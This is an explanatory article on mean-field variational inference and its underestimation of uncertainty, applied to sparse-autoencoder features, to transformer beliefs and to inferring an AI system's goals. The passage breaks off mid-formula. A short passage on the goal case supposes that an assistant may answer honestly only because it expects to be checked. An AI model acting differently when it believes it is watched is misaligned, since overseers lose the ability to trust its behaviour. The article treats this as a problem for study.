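# Mean-field variational inference when the latent variables are an AI system's features or goals

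## What does a mean-field approximation assume, and what are the latent variables in an AI system?

Mean-field variational inference approximates a probability distribution over many unobserved quantities with a simpler one in which the quantities are independent of one another. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it when the exact calculation would take too long. The approximation discards every correlation between the quantities and usually understates the uncertainty in each. Mean-field methods come from statistical physics, where they played a large part in the study of spin glasses (disordered magnets). *Advances in Variational Inference* (Zhang, Bütepage and colleagues, 2017) dates variational inference to the 1980s, with neural networks among its early applications.

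Researchers now try to infer unobserved quantities in AI systems, including the concepts a network represents internally and the goals behind its behaviour. Whether the mean-field error carries over to this work depends on what the data are, which variables are latent, and who or what does the inferring.

### Latent variables and the posterior

A latent variable is a quantity that an observer cannot see and must infer from data. A latent-variable model describes how the latent variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ and the data $x$ arise together:

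$$p(z, x) = p(z)\,p(x \mid z).$$

The prior $p(z)$ gives the probability of each setting of the latent variables before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ gives the probability of the data under each setting. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over latent variables once the data are in:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z, x)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \int p(z, x)\,dz.$$

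The numerator is usually easy to compute. The denominator, called the "evidence", is harder because it sums the joint probability over every possible setting of the latent variables. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2018), in *Variational Inference*, work through a clustering model in which each of $n$ data points comes from one of $K$ clusters with unknown centres. In this model, the evidence has $K^n$ terms, one for each way of assigning points to clusters. With five clusters and a hundred points, that is about $10^{70}$ terms.

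Markov chain Monte Carlo, the older solution to this problem, draws samples from the posterior without computing the evidence. It is exact in the limit of many samples but often slow. Variational inference instead uses optimisation to find an approximate posterior.

### The evidence lower bound

The optimisation starts from a family of manageable distributions $q(z)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

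$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z \mid x)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ means an average over $q$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, and the version with the approximation $q$ in first place goes by the name of reverse KL. Because the average runs over $q$, the divergence becomes large when $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none. Leaving out a region where the posterior does have probability costs much less. So if the posterior has two well-separated peaks and $q$ can have only one, the best $q$ covers one peak and ignores the other.

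As it stands the divergence is no use, since it contains the posterior that nobody can compute. Substituting $p(z \mid x) = p(z,x)/p(x)$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z, x)] + \log p(x).$$

The last term comes out of the average because it does not depend on $z$. Rearranged, this is

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z, x)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)]}_{\mathrm{ELBO}(q)} + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

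The left side is the same for every $q$, so raising the first term on the right lowers the divergence by the same amount. Computing that term requires only the joint distribution, which the model defines. Because the divergence is never negative, the term can never exceed $\log p(x)$, and it is therefore called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It can also be written as $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z))$, which trades off explaining the data against staying near the prior.

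### The factorised family and its update

Nothing so far involves independence. The mean-field step is the choice of family:

$$q(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} q_i(z_i).$$

Each factor $q_i$ may have any shape, and the only restriction is the product form. The family can therefore match the distribution of any single latent variable but cannot represent correlations between variables. As Blei and colleagues stress, this family is not a model of the data $x$, which enter only through the ELBO.

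The product form pays off because it allows the optimisation to proceed one factor at a time. Hold every factor except $q_i$ fixed, and write $\mathbb{E}_{-i}$ for the average over the others. The parts of the ELBO that depend on $q_i$ are

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_i}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{-i}[\log p(x, z)]\,\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q_i}[\log q_i(z_i)].$$

Now define a distribution $\bar p(z_i)$ proportional to $\exp(\mathbb{E}_{-i}[\log p(x,z)])$. Up to a constant, the expression above equals $-\mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \bar p)$, which is largest when $q_i = \bar p$. The best factor, given the others, is therefore

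$$\log q_i(z_i) = \mathbb{E}_{-i}[\log p(x, z)] + \text{constant}.$$

The algorithm applies this update to each latent variable in turn and repeats the cycle until the ELBO stops rising. An update never lowers the ELBO, but the end point may be a local optimum that depends on where the algorithm started. The method is called "mean-field" because each latent variable's update depends on an average over the others, just as each particle in the physics model responds to the average field of its neighbours.

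### Two causes and one sum

Gutmann (2022), in *Pen & Paper Exercises in Machine Learning*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Two latent variables $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The observer sees only their sum plus standard normal noise, $x = y_1 + y_2 + n$. The log of the joint distribution is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\big[y_1^2 + y_2^2 + (x - y_1 - y_2)^2\big] = -\tfrac12\big[2y_1^2 + 2y_2^2 + 2y_1y_2 - 2xy_1 - 2xy_2 + x^2\big].$$

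In this case the exact posterior is available. It is a normal distribution in which both latent variables have mean $x/3$, with covariance matrix

$$\frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The means make sense because $x$ is split evenly among three equally variable quantities. The covariance is negative because $y_1$ and $y_2$ have to add up to a roughly fixed total, so if $y_1$ was larger than expected, $y_2$ was probably smaller. $y_1$ and $y_2$ each have variance $2/3$, and their correlation is $-1/2$.

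For the mean-field version, average the log joint over $y_2$, whose current mean is $m_2$, and keep only the terms that contain $y_1$:

$$\log q_1(y_1) = -\tfrac12\big[2y_1^2 - 2y_1(x - m_2)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

This is a normal distribution with variance $1/2$ and mean $m_1 = (x - m_2)/2$. By symmetry, $q_2$ has variance $1/2$ and mean $m_2 = (x - m_1)/2$. The normal shape follows from the model and doesn't have to be assumed.

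Suppose $x = 3$ and the algorithm starts with $m_2 = 0$. The first update gives $m_1 = 1.5$, the next $m_2 = 0.75$, then $m_1 = 1.125$ and $m_2 \approx 0.94$. The means close in on 1, which is the right answer. The variances are $1/2$ from the first pass and never move, a quarter below the true $2/3$. That $1/2$ is the variance $y_1$ would have if someone revealed the exact value of $y_2$. The update puts an average in place of $y_2$, and the doubt about $y_2$ drops out of the calculation. (How large the shortfall gets depends on how strongly the latent variables are correlated.)

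Any product distribution would miss the correlation in this example, but the narrow variances come from minimising reverse KL. The family also contains the product of the two exact marginals, each with variance $2/3$, which gives the correct distribution for $y_1$ and $y_2$ individually. Its divergence from the posterior is about 0.19, compared with 0.14 for the narrower solution, so it is not the optimum. A system that tracks latent variables separately but does not minimise reverse KL could lose the correlations and still have the right uncertainty about each variable.

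### Independent before the data, dependent after

In the sum example, the prior is correctly factorised because $y_1$ and $y_2$ really are independent, but the posterior is still correlated. Independence in the prior and independence in the approximate posterior are separate assumptions, which are easy to confuse because both look like a product over $i$.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, use both a factorised prior and a factorised posterior to find features in neural networks. Their model consists of a likelihood, a prior that is a product of independent on/off distributions, and an approximate posterior of the same form. (They minimise "free energy", which is the ELBO with its sign reversed.) The factorised prior is an empirical claim that features turn on independently across the data, so data could show it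 to be false. The factorised posterior is a computational choice, and it can be a poor approximation even when the prior is exactly right.

The likelihood couples the latent variables. Rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn, and whether the sprinkler is on may have nothing to do with the weather. But once someone sees that the grass is wet, evidence for one cause makes the other less likely, a pattern called explaining away. If the roof is wet too, for example, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely.

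The coupling vanishes if the likelihood also splits into one term per latent variable. Take the linear model that most of this research uses,

$$x = \sum_i z_i \phi_i + \varepsilon,$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a fixed vector, $z_i$ is its strength and $\varepsilon$ is normal noise of equal size in every direction. The cross terms between $z_i$ and $z_j$ in the log-likelihood are proportional to the inner product of $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$. If all the vectors are perpendicular and the prior is factorised, the posterior is factorised too and the mean-field approximation is exact. So a lot depends on whether the directions in a neural network overlap.

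### Activations, features and dictionaries

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one) or each patch of an image, a layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. The entries of that vector, called neurons, are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that represent something, such as "this text is in French".

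The term "feature" is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they admitted it is slightly circular. Usage still varies. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use "feature" for the number a method computes and "concept" for the meaning people attach to it.

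If features are directions, an activation is their weighted sum, as in the linear model above, with $x$ the activation and $z_i$ the strength of feature $i$. The set of directions $\phi_i$ is the dictionary. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that when features were sparse, meaning that each was rarely active, the networks used nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they had dimensions. This is called superposition. It causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Superposition therefore rules out the convenient case in which perpendicular directions make the mean-field approximation exact.

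In small artificial networks the experimenter can inspect the feature directions. In a trained language model nobody knows them, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review the methods that estimate them from activations or weights. The best-known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the larger one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard version. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature,

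$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths as $\hat x = c + \sum_i z_i \phi_i$, where $c$ is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all of these, dictionary included, to make the average of

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|\phi_i\|$$

as small as possible. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total feature strength, which pushes most $z_i$ to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest strengths.

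Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some features were easy to interpret, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

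The literature has grown quickly since. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 studies on language processing alone. The results are mixed. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs have often done worse than simple baselines at detecting or steering a concept chosen in advance, and better at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for.

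In statistical terms, the encoder performs amortised inference, because one trained function replaces a separate optimisation for each input. It returns a single number per feature with no measure of uncertainty, so its output looks more like a point estimate than a posterior.

### Three inference problems

"Latent variables in an AI system" can mean at least three things, and the mean-field question comes out differently for each.

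| | Who or what infers | Data | Latent variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature case | An analyst with access to the network's internals | Activations | Feature strengths, and usually the dictionary |
| Belief case | The network | The tokens so far | Hidden states of the process that produces the tokens |
| Goal case | An analyst who sees only behaviour | Actions and outputs | The goals or reward function behind them |

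When the latent variables are an AI system's features, the data are the network's activations, which an analyst with full access can read exactly, although people sometimes call them hidden. The decomposition of those activations into features is latent and has to be inferred. Templeton and colleagues note in a footnote that neuroscientists first used sparse dictionary learning to model biological neurons as the factors behind images, whereas interpretability researchers treat the neurons as the data and the features as the factors to infer.

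Perfect measurement does not remove the uncertainty. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single number stores two on/off features pointing in opposite directions, so that $x = z_1 - z_2$. A reading of 1 or $-1$ determines both features, but a reading of 0 means that both are off or both are on. If each is on independently 10% of the time, the chance that both are on given a reading of 0 is about 1.2%. The posterior then puts all its probability on "both" and "neither", and no product of independent distributions can reproduce that.

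Here, the noise term $\varepsilon$ stands for whatever the dictionary fails to capture. It cannot be measurement error, because the analyst records activations exactly. The dictionary is itself uncertain, and better inference about feature strengths will not always reduce that uncertainty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably tell two features apart if they always occur together in the data.

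In the **belief case**, the network does the inferring instead of the analyst. For *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to predict tokens from artificial processes with hidden states. The network receives only the tokens, but it needs information about the hidden states to predict well. A "belief" here is a vector, recoverable from the network's activations, that encodes what the tokens so far imply about the hidden states and therefore about future tokens.

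When the process has several parts, the network could encode one joint belief or a separate belief for each part. With the five three-dimensional parts in these experiments, a joint belief needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions and separate beliefs need 10. Separate beliefs lose the correlations between parts, as a mean-field approximation does, unless the parts are independent given the tokens. But the network was trained to predict the next token, not to minimize reverse KL to a posterior over hidden states, so there is no automatic reason to expect the narrow variances as well.

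When the latent variables are goals, an analyst who sees only a system's behaviour can infer a reward posterior, a distribution over the reward functions that fit that behaviour. Explanations compete, as in the wet lawn example. Suppose an assistant gives honest answers throughout a test. It may value honesty, or it may value approval and expect someone to check. The more weight one explanation gets, the less the behaviour supports the other. An analyst who scores "values honesty" and "expects to be checked" separately loses this dependence.

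An AI system's goals remain latent even when an analyst has access to its internals and can compute its features' activity from the activations. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, one of the features that became active represented an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They warned against inferring malicious goals from this, since the model might use such a feature for something as harmless as explaining that it is trained to be safe.

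## How much uncertainty does the approximation lose, and in which directions?

The mean-field error has an exact formula when the posterior is multivariate normal (Gaussian), as in the example with two causes and one sum. Linear models with Gaussian priors and Gaussian noise always have a Gaussian posterior, and many other models have an approximately Gaussian one when there is plenty of data.

### Why the variances come out too small

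Let the posterior have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each diagonal entry $\Sigma_{ii}$ is a marginal variance, the uncertainty about $z_i$ when all the other latent variables are free to vary. The inverse, $\Lambda = \Sigma^{-1}$, is the precision matrix, which appears directly in the log posterior:

$$\log p(z \mid x) = -\tfrac12 (z-\mu)^\top \Lambda\, (z-\mu) + \text{constant}.$$

An off-diagonal entry $\Lambda_{ij}$ multiplies the product of $z_i$ and $z_j$, so it shows whether the two are directly coupled.

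As a function of $z_i$ alone this expression is quadratic, so the mean-field update always returns a normal factor. The search can therefore stick to products of normal distributions without missing the optimum. For a product with means $\nu_i$ and variances $\psi_i$ over $m$ latent variables,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac12\Big[(\nu-\mu)^\top\Lambda(\nu-\mu) + \sum_i \big(\Lambda_{ii}\psi_i - \log\psi_i\big) + \log|\Sigma| - m\Big].$$

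The first term is zero when $\nu = \mu$ and positive otherwise, so the approximation gets the mean exactly right. Each variance then has a term to itself. Setting the derivative $\Lambda_{ii} - 1/\psi_i$ to zero gives

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}.$$

As in the two-cause example, this is a conditional variance: with the other latent variables fixed, the only quadratic term in $z_i$ is $-\tfrac12\Lambda_{ii}z_i^2$, which belongs to a normal distribution with variance $1/\Lambda_{ii}$. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this to give a short proof that the approximation can never overstate a marginal variance. Write $z_{-i}$ for all the latent variables except $z_i$. By the law of total variance,

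$$\Sigma_{ii} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(z_i \mid z_{-i})\big]}_{1/\Lambda_{ii}} + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[z_i \mid z_{-i}]\big) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}.$$

Mean-field drops the second term. The two variances agree only when $z_i$ is uncorrelated with every other latent variable.

We can also write the loss as $\psi_i/\Sigma_{ii} = 1 - R_i^2$, where $R_i^2$ is the share of the variance in $z_i$ that a linear regression on the other latent variables would explain. The mean-field variance $\psi_i$ is the residual variance of that regression, even though nobody can observe the other latent variables.

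### Two variables with correlation 0.9

Take two latent variables, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both mean-field variances are 0.19. A 95% interval for $z_1$ computed from the approximation contains only about 61% of the true posterior probability.

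The result is different for combinations of the two variables. The contours of this posterior are long, thin ellipses, while the mean-field contours are circles. The long axis of the ellipses points along $(1,1)$, where the variables rise and fall together, and the short axis points along $(1,-1)$, where one rises as the other falls.

| Direction (unit length) | True variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
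| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $z_1$ or $z_2$ alone | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Along $(1,1)$ | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| Along $(1,-1)$ | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.9 |

So mean-field understates the uncertainty in the sum of the two variables tenfold and overstates the uncertainty in their difference almost twofold. The usual warning that mean-field is overconfident is correct for each latent variable on its own, but not for some combinations of them, such as the difference.

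### Many variables, and weak correlations

Suppose all $m$ latent variables have the same correlation $\varepsilon$ with one another. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, derive the ratio for this case:

$$\frac{\psi_i}{\Sigma_{ii}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1+(m-1)\varepsilon\big)}{1+(m-2)\varepsilon}.$$

With two variables this is $1-\varepsilon^2$, or 0.19 in the example above. For a fixed positive $\varepsilon$ it falls towards $1-\varepsilon$ as $m$ grows. At a correlation of 0.5, the approximation loses a quarter of the variance with two variables, 45% with ten, and half in the limit.

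Weak correlations can make mean-field variances far too small when there are many of them. In an extension of the earlier example, the observer sees the sum of $m$ standard normal causes plus standard normal noise. The posterior correlation between any two causes is then $-1/m$. With 100 causes that is $-0.01$, which few people would notice in a correlation table. The true variance of each cause is $100/101$, or about 0.99, because one observation gives little information about any single cause. The mean-field variance is still $1/2$, as it was with two causes, because it is the variance a cause would have if the other 99 were known. If the noise variance drops from 1 to 0.01, the mean-field variance drops to about 0.01 while the true one stays at about 0.99.

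### The shrinkage-delinkage trade-off

Entropy measures the spread of a whole joint distribution with one number. For a normal distribution it equals $\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|$ plus a constant, where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Margossian and Saul split the entropy error into two opposing parts:

$$H(p) - H(q) = \underbrace{\tfrac12\sum_i \log\frac{\Sigma_{ii}}{\psi_i}}_{\text{shrinkage}} \;-\; \underbrace{\tfrac12\log\frac{1}{|C|}}_{\text{delinkage}},$$

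where $C$ is the posterior's correlation matrix. Shrinkage is the loss of entropy from the narrow variances. Delinkage works the other way, because independent variables have more joint freedom than correlated ones with the same variances. In the 0.9 example shrinkage is 1.66 and delinkage 0.83, which leaves a gap of 0.83.

Shrinkage always wins. At the optimum each $\Lambda_{ii}\psi_i$ equals 1, so these terms sum to $m$ and cancel the $-m$ in the formula for the divergence. What remains is $\tfrac12\log|\Sigma| - \tfrac12\sum_i\log\psi_i$, which is the entropy gap. The gap therefore equals the minimised KL divergence and cannot be negative. (The divergence of 0.14 in the two-cause example is also that example's entropy gap.)

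A small gap does not mean that the variances are any good. With every correlation at 0.9 and every true variance at 1, the formulas give the following:

| Latent variables | Mean-field variance | Entropy gap | Gap per variable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.83 | 0.415 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 1.73 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 2.90 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 4.05 | 0.004 |

The total gap grows only like $\log m$, so the gap per variable goes to zero as $m$ grows, while each variable's estimated variance stays about ten times too small. With 100 variables, the posterior has variance 90.1 along the direction in which all the variables move together, and variance 0.1 in each of the 99 directions perpendicular to it. Mean-field assigns a variance of 0.101 to every direction, which is nearly right for the 99 but far too small for the shared one. Entropy depends on the sum of the log variances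 across directions, so an error in one direction hardly affects the average, even though that direction supplies 90% of each variable's variance.

The ELBO falls short of $\log p(x)$ by this same KL divergence, so even an analyst who knew that the bound was tight to within 0.004 per variable could not conclude that the reported uncertainties were right to within a factor of ten.

Minimising a different divergence changes which quantities are wrong but doesn't remove the error. Margossian and colleagues prove that if the posterior has any correlations, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three quantities: the marginal variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix or the determinant of the covariance matrix. Minimising reverse KL matches the precisions. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ instead matches the marginal variances, but it is usually hard to compute and makes the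 entropy too large. In the example with correlation 0.9, it gives a variance of 1 in every direction, which is correct for each variable but ten times too large along $(1,-1)$.

### Predictions err in the other direction

People often infer latent variables to compute a prediction, which usually combines several of them. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regression, where the output $y$ is $\theta^\top x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The latent variables are the weights $\theta$, which have independent normal priors with the same variance $1/\alpha$. For an input $x$, the variance of $\theta^\top x$ is $x^\top\Sigma x$ under the exact posterior and $x^\top\Psi x$ under mean-field, where $\Psi$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\psi_i$.

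Odgers and colleagues compare the mean-field and true variances along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are the axes of the elliptical contours. The ratio of mean-field to true variance, averaged over these axes, is always 1. In the 0.9 example, the ratios are 0.1 and 1.9, which average to 1. This holds in general because the ratios along the $m$ axes sum to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\Lambda\Psi$, which is $\sum_i\Lambda_{ii}\psi_i = m$. Odgers and colleagues remark that they have no intuitive explanation for the result. One possible explanation is that, at the optimum, multiplying all the mean-field variances by a common factor cannot lower the divergence. If the ratios averaged more than 1, shrinking all the variances slightly would lower it, and if they averaged less than 1, inflating them slightly would.

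So if mean-field is too confident in some of these directions it must be underconfident in others, and the data determine which. Training inputs reduce the uncertainty most in the directions where they vary most. Those become the short axes of the posterior, where mean-field overstates the variance. For inputs drawn from the training set, the average excess is

$$\text{average of } x^\top\Psi x - \text{average of } x^\top\Sigma x = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{N}\sum_i\big(\Sigma_{ii} - \psi_i\big) \;\ge\; 0,$$

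where $N$ is the number of training inputs. This follows from $\Lambda = X^\top X/\sigma^2 + \alpha I$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, together with the fact that $\Lambda\Sigma$ and $\Lambda\Psi$ have the same trace. The variance that mean-field removes from the individual weights thus comes back, scaled down, as extra variance in familiar predictions. The proof needs equal prior variances, and the excess shrinks to nothing as the prior becomes flat, provided that the inputs vary in every direction.

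The 0.9 posterior arises in this setting if the prior variance is 1.9 and all the training inputs lie along $(1,-1)$. For a new unit-length input along $(1,-1)$, the true predictive variance is 0.1 and mean-field gives 0.19. The data contain no information about inputs along $(1,1)$, so for a unit-length input in that direction the true variance is still 1.9, as in the prior, but mean-field again gives 0.19. An analyst using the mean-field predictive variance to flag unfamiliar inputs could not distinguish these two inputs.

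The overstatement can get much worse in high dimensions. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the training inputs all lie along the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, with enough data to reduce the true variance along it to about 0.01. The mean-field variance in that direction is 0.02 with two weights but 0.91 with 1,024, which is close to the prior variance. This happens because each $1/\psi_i$ is an average of the posterior precisions over all 1,024 axes, and 1,023 of them are still at the prior. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field prediction reverts to the prior as the number of weights goes to infinity. Their proof assumes that the true variance along the data direction stays fixed, which requires the inputs to keep roughly the same length as weights are added.

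Their experiments agree with the theory. When they fitted the same one-dimensional curve with 16 and then 1,024 basis functions, the exact predictions hardly changed, but the mean-field intervals went from about right to far too wide. On several standard regression datasets, they also looked for the multiplier on the mean-field variances that brought predictions closest to the exact ones. It was below 1 for training inputs and similar test inputs, but higher, and often above 1, for inputs outside the training range. The evidence for neural networks is weaker because, although a network of width 512 had wider intervals than one of width 16 on the same data, there was no exact posterior to compare them with.

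### What this implies for overlapping features

The same algebra applies to the linear model of activations, $x = \sum_i z_i\phi_i + \varepsilon$, if the feature strengths $z_i$ have standard normal priors. Real features are sparse, so this prior is a simplification, but it allows an exact answer. Suppose there are $m$ directions $\phi_i$ of unit length in $n$ dimensions, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Then $\Lambda_{ii} = 1 + 1/\sigma^2$, so every mean-field variance is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, regardless of how many features there are or how much they overlap.

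One $n$-dimensional activation can constrain at most $n$ directions in the $m$-dimensional space of feature strengths, and the other $m-n$ keep their prior variance of 1. The true posterior's marginal variances therefore average at least $1 - n/m$. With twice as many features as dimensions and a noise variance of 0.01, mean-field gives every strength a variance of about 0.01, but the true average is at least 0.5.

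With only two features, the variance lost depends on the angle between their directions. When the noise is small, the approximation loses about 1% of the variance if the cosine between the directions is 0.1, and about 81% if it is 0.9. Nearly perpendicular pairs therefore lose little, and the large losses in superposition come from the number of features that could explain the same activation.

The regression theorem also applies here, with each coordinate of the activation treated as a training input. A mean-field posterior over strengths would understate the uncertainty about individual features and, on average, overstate the uncertainty about their combined reconstruction. Good reconstruction is therefore little evidence that the strengths are well determined. A sparse prior could change these figures considerably, because the strengths of a few active features may be much easier to determine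 than those of many.

### When the posterior is not normal

The limit on what a factorised approximation can match holds for any posterior with a finite covariance matrix, since its proof assumes nothing else, but the formula $\psi_i = 1/\Lambda_{ii}$ can fail when the posterior is not normal. *Metric Gaussian Variational Inference* (Knollmüller and Enßlin, 2019) gives a more general condition, that the inverse covariance of the best normal approximation equals the curvature of $-\log p$ averaged over $q$. For a product of normals, each factor's inverse variance equals the matching diagonal entry of that averaged curvature. A normal posterior has curvature $\Lambda$ everywhere, which recovers the formula. In other posteriors the curvature varies, and the resulting variance can be larger or smaller than the true one.

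The formula above applies again when there is enough data. Under regularity conditions, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem says that the posterior over a fixed set of parameters approaches a normal distribution as observations accumulate. *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (2017) proves a variational version. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) shows that, in models without additional latent variables, the mean-field limit has the correct precision matrix with its off-diagonal entries set to zero, as in the formula. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (2019) reports the same result when the model is wrong. More data therefore shrinks both the true and the mean-field variances without changing their ratio.

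These theorems concern quantities that all the observations share, such as the dictionary when the observations are tokens. But each token has its own feature strengths and only one activation from which to infer them, so collecting more tokens doesn't bring the posterior over any one token's strengths closer to a normal distribution.

The approximation's mean is more reliable than its variance. Margossian and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, prove that a factorised normal approximation finds the exact mean if the posterior is symmetric about a point and its logarithm is concave, which rules out separate peaks. In a logistic regression, the estimated mean was accurate with no data, when the posterior was the symmetric prior, and with 128 observations. It was inaccurate with four observations, when the posterior was lopsided.

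The total error is also bounded when the posterior's log density curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount $a$. *Stability of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the bound from Lacker, Mukherjee and Yeung. The squared Wasserstein distance between $q$ and the posterior, which measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other, is at most $2/a^3$ times the summed squares of the log density's off-diagonal second derivatives, averaged over $q$. Weak coupling therefore means a small error, but the bound can be very loose. In the 0.9 example it is about 308, while the actual squared distance is about 0.9.

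Mean-field approximations tend to underestimate variances, but not for every variable. In a 2023 paper, Margossian and Saul fitted factorised normal approximations to five posteriors from applied Bayesian models and to one artificial mixture. For the applied models, they took the true variances from long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs. Some mean-field variances were too large, notably in a model of how coaching affected test scores in eight schools. But the ratio of true to estimated variance, averaged over the variables, was above 1 in all six cases. In the five applied models, this average was also close to what the formula predicts for a normal posterior with the same covariance. It is therefore fair to say that mean-field variances are too small on average for posteriors like these, though this may not hold for a particular latent variable. The overestimates can't be attributed to factorising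 alone, because the approximation also forced a normal shape on each variable.

The shrinkage was far larger than the formula predicts for the artificial mixture, which had two well-separated peaks. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) explains why. Take two equally likely peaks at $(-3,-3)$ and $(3,3)$, each a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. Overall, each variable has mean 0 and variance 10, and their correlation is again 0.9. A product distribution that covered both peaks equally would make the signs of $z_1$ and $z_2$ independent, so they would disagree half the time, but the posterior gives almost no probability to disagreement. Reverse KL penalizes this so heavily that the optimum is near one peak, with a variance of about 1 and a mean near 3 or $-3$, depending on where the algorithm started. For a normal posterior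 with the same mean and covariance, mean-field inference would give a variance of 1.9 and the correct mean of 0.

If the posterior has two completely separated peaks and each is itself a product distribution, the optimal approximation puts all its probability on the heavier peak, so a 51 to 49 split becomes certainty. This is harmless when the peaks are the same solution with its labels swapped, as when two features in a dictionary trade places, but it is a serious error when they are rival explanations of the data. On/off latent variables easily produce posteriors with rival explanations.

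## What goes wrong when a latent variable is either on or off?

An on/off latent variable takes the value 1 or 0, so a single number $r$, the probability that it is on, describes its whole distribution. When the posterior is normal, the mean-field approximation can reduce a variable's variance without changing its mean. An on/off variable has variance $r(1-r)$, and the only way to reduce it is to move $r$ towards 0 or 1, so the approximation overstates the probability of one value. When two explanations fit the data equally well, it often assigns one a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

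### Explaining away

Rival explanations usually come from explaining away, as with the rain and the sprinkler. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) gives the example of a house that jumps, which could be caused by an earthquake or by a truck hitting the house. The two causes are independent, and each is about 22,000 times as likely to be absent as present. Either one alone gives the house an even chance of jumping.

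Once the house has jumped, the posterior gives about 0.5 to "only the earthquake", about 0.5 to "only the truck", and about 0.00005 each to "both" and "neither". Each cause has a probability of 0.5, but learning that there was an earthquake would cut the probability of a truck to about 0.0001.

Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, state the exact condition for this. Two independent causes become negatively dependent, given evidence $e$, when

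$$p(e \mid 1,1)\,p(e \mid 0,0) < p(e \mid 1,0)\,p(e \mid 0,1),$$

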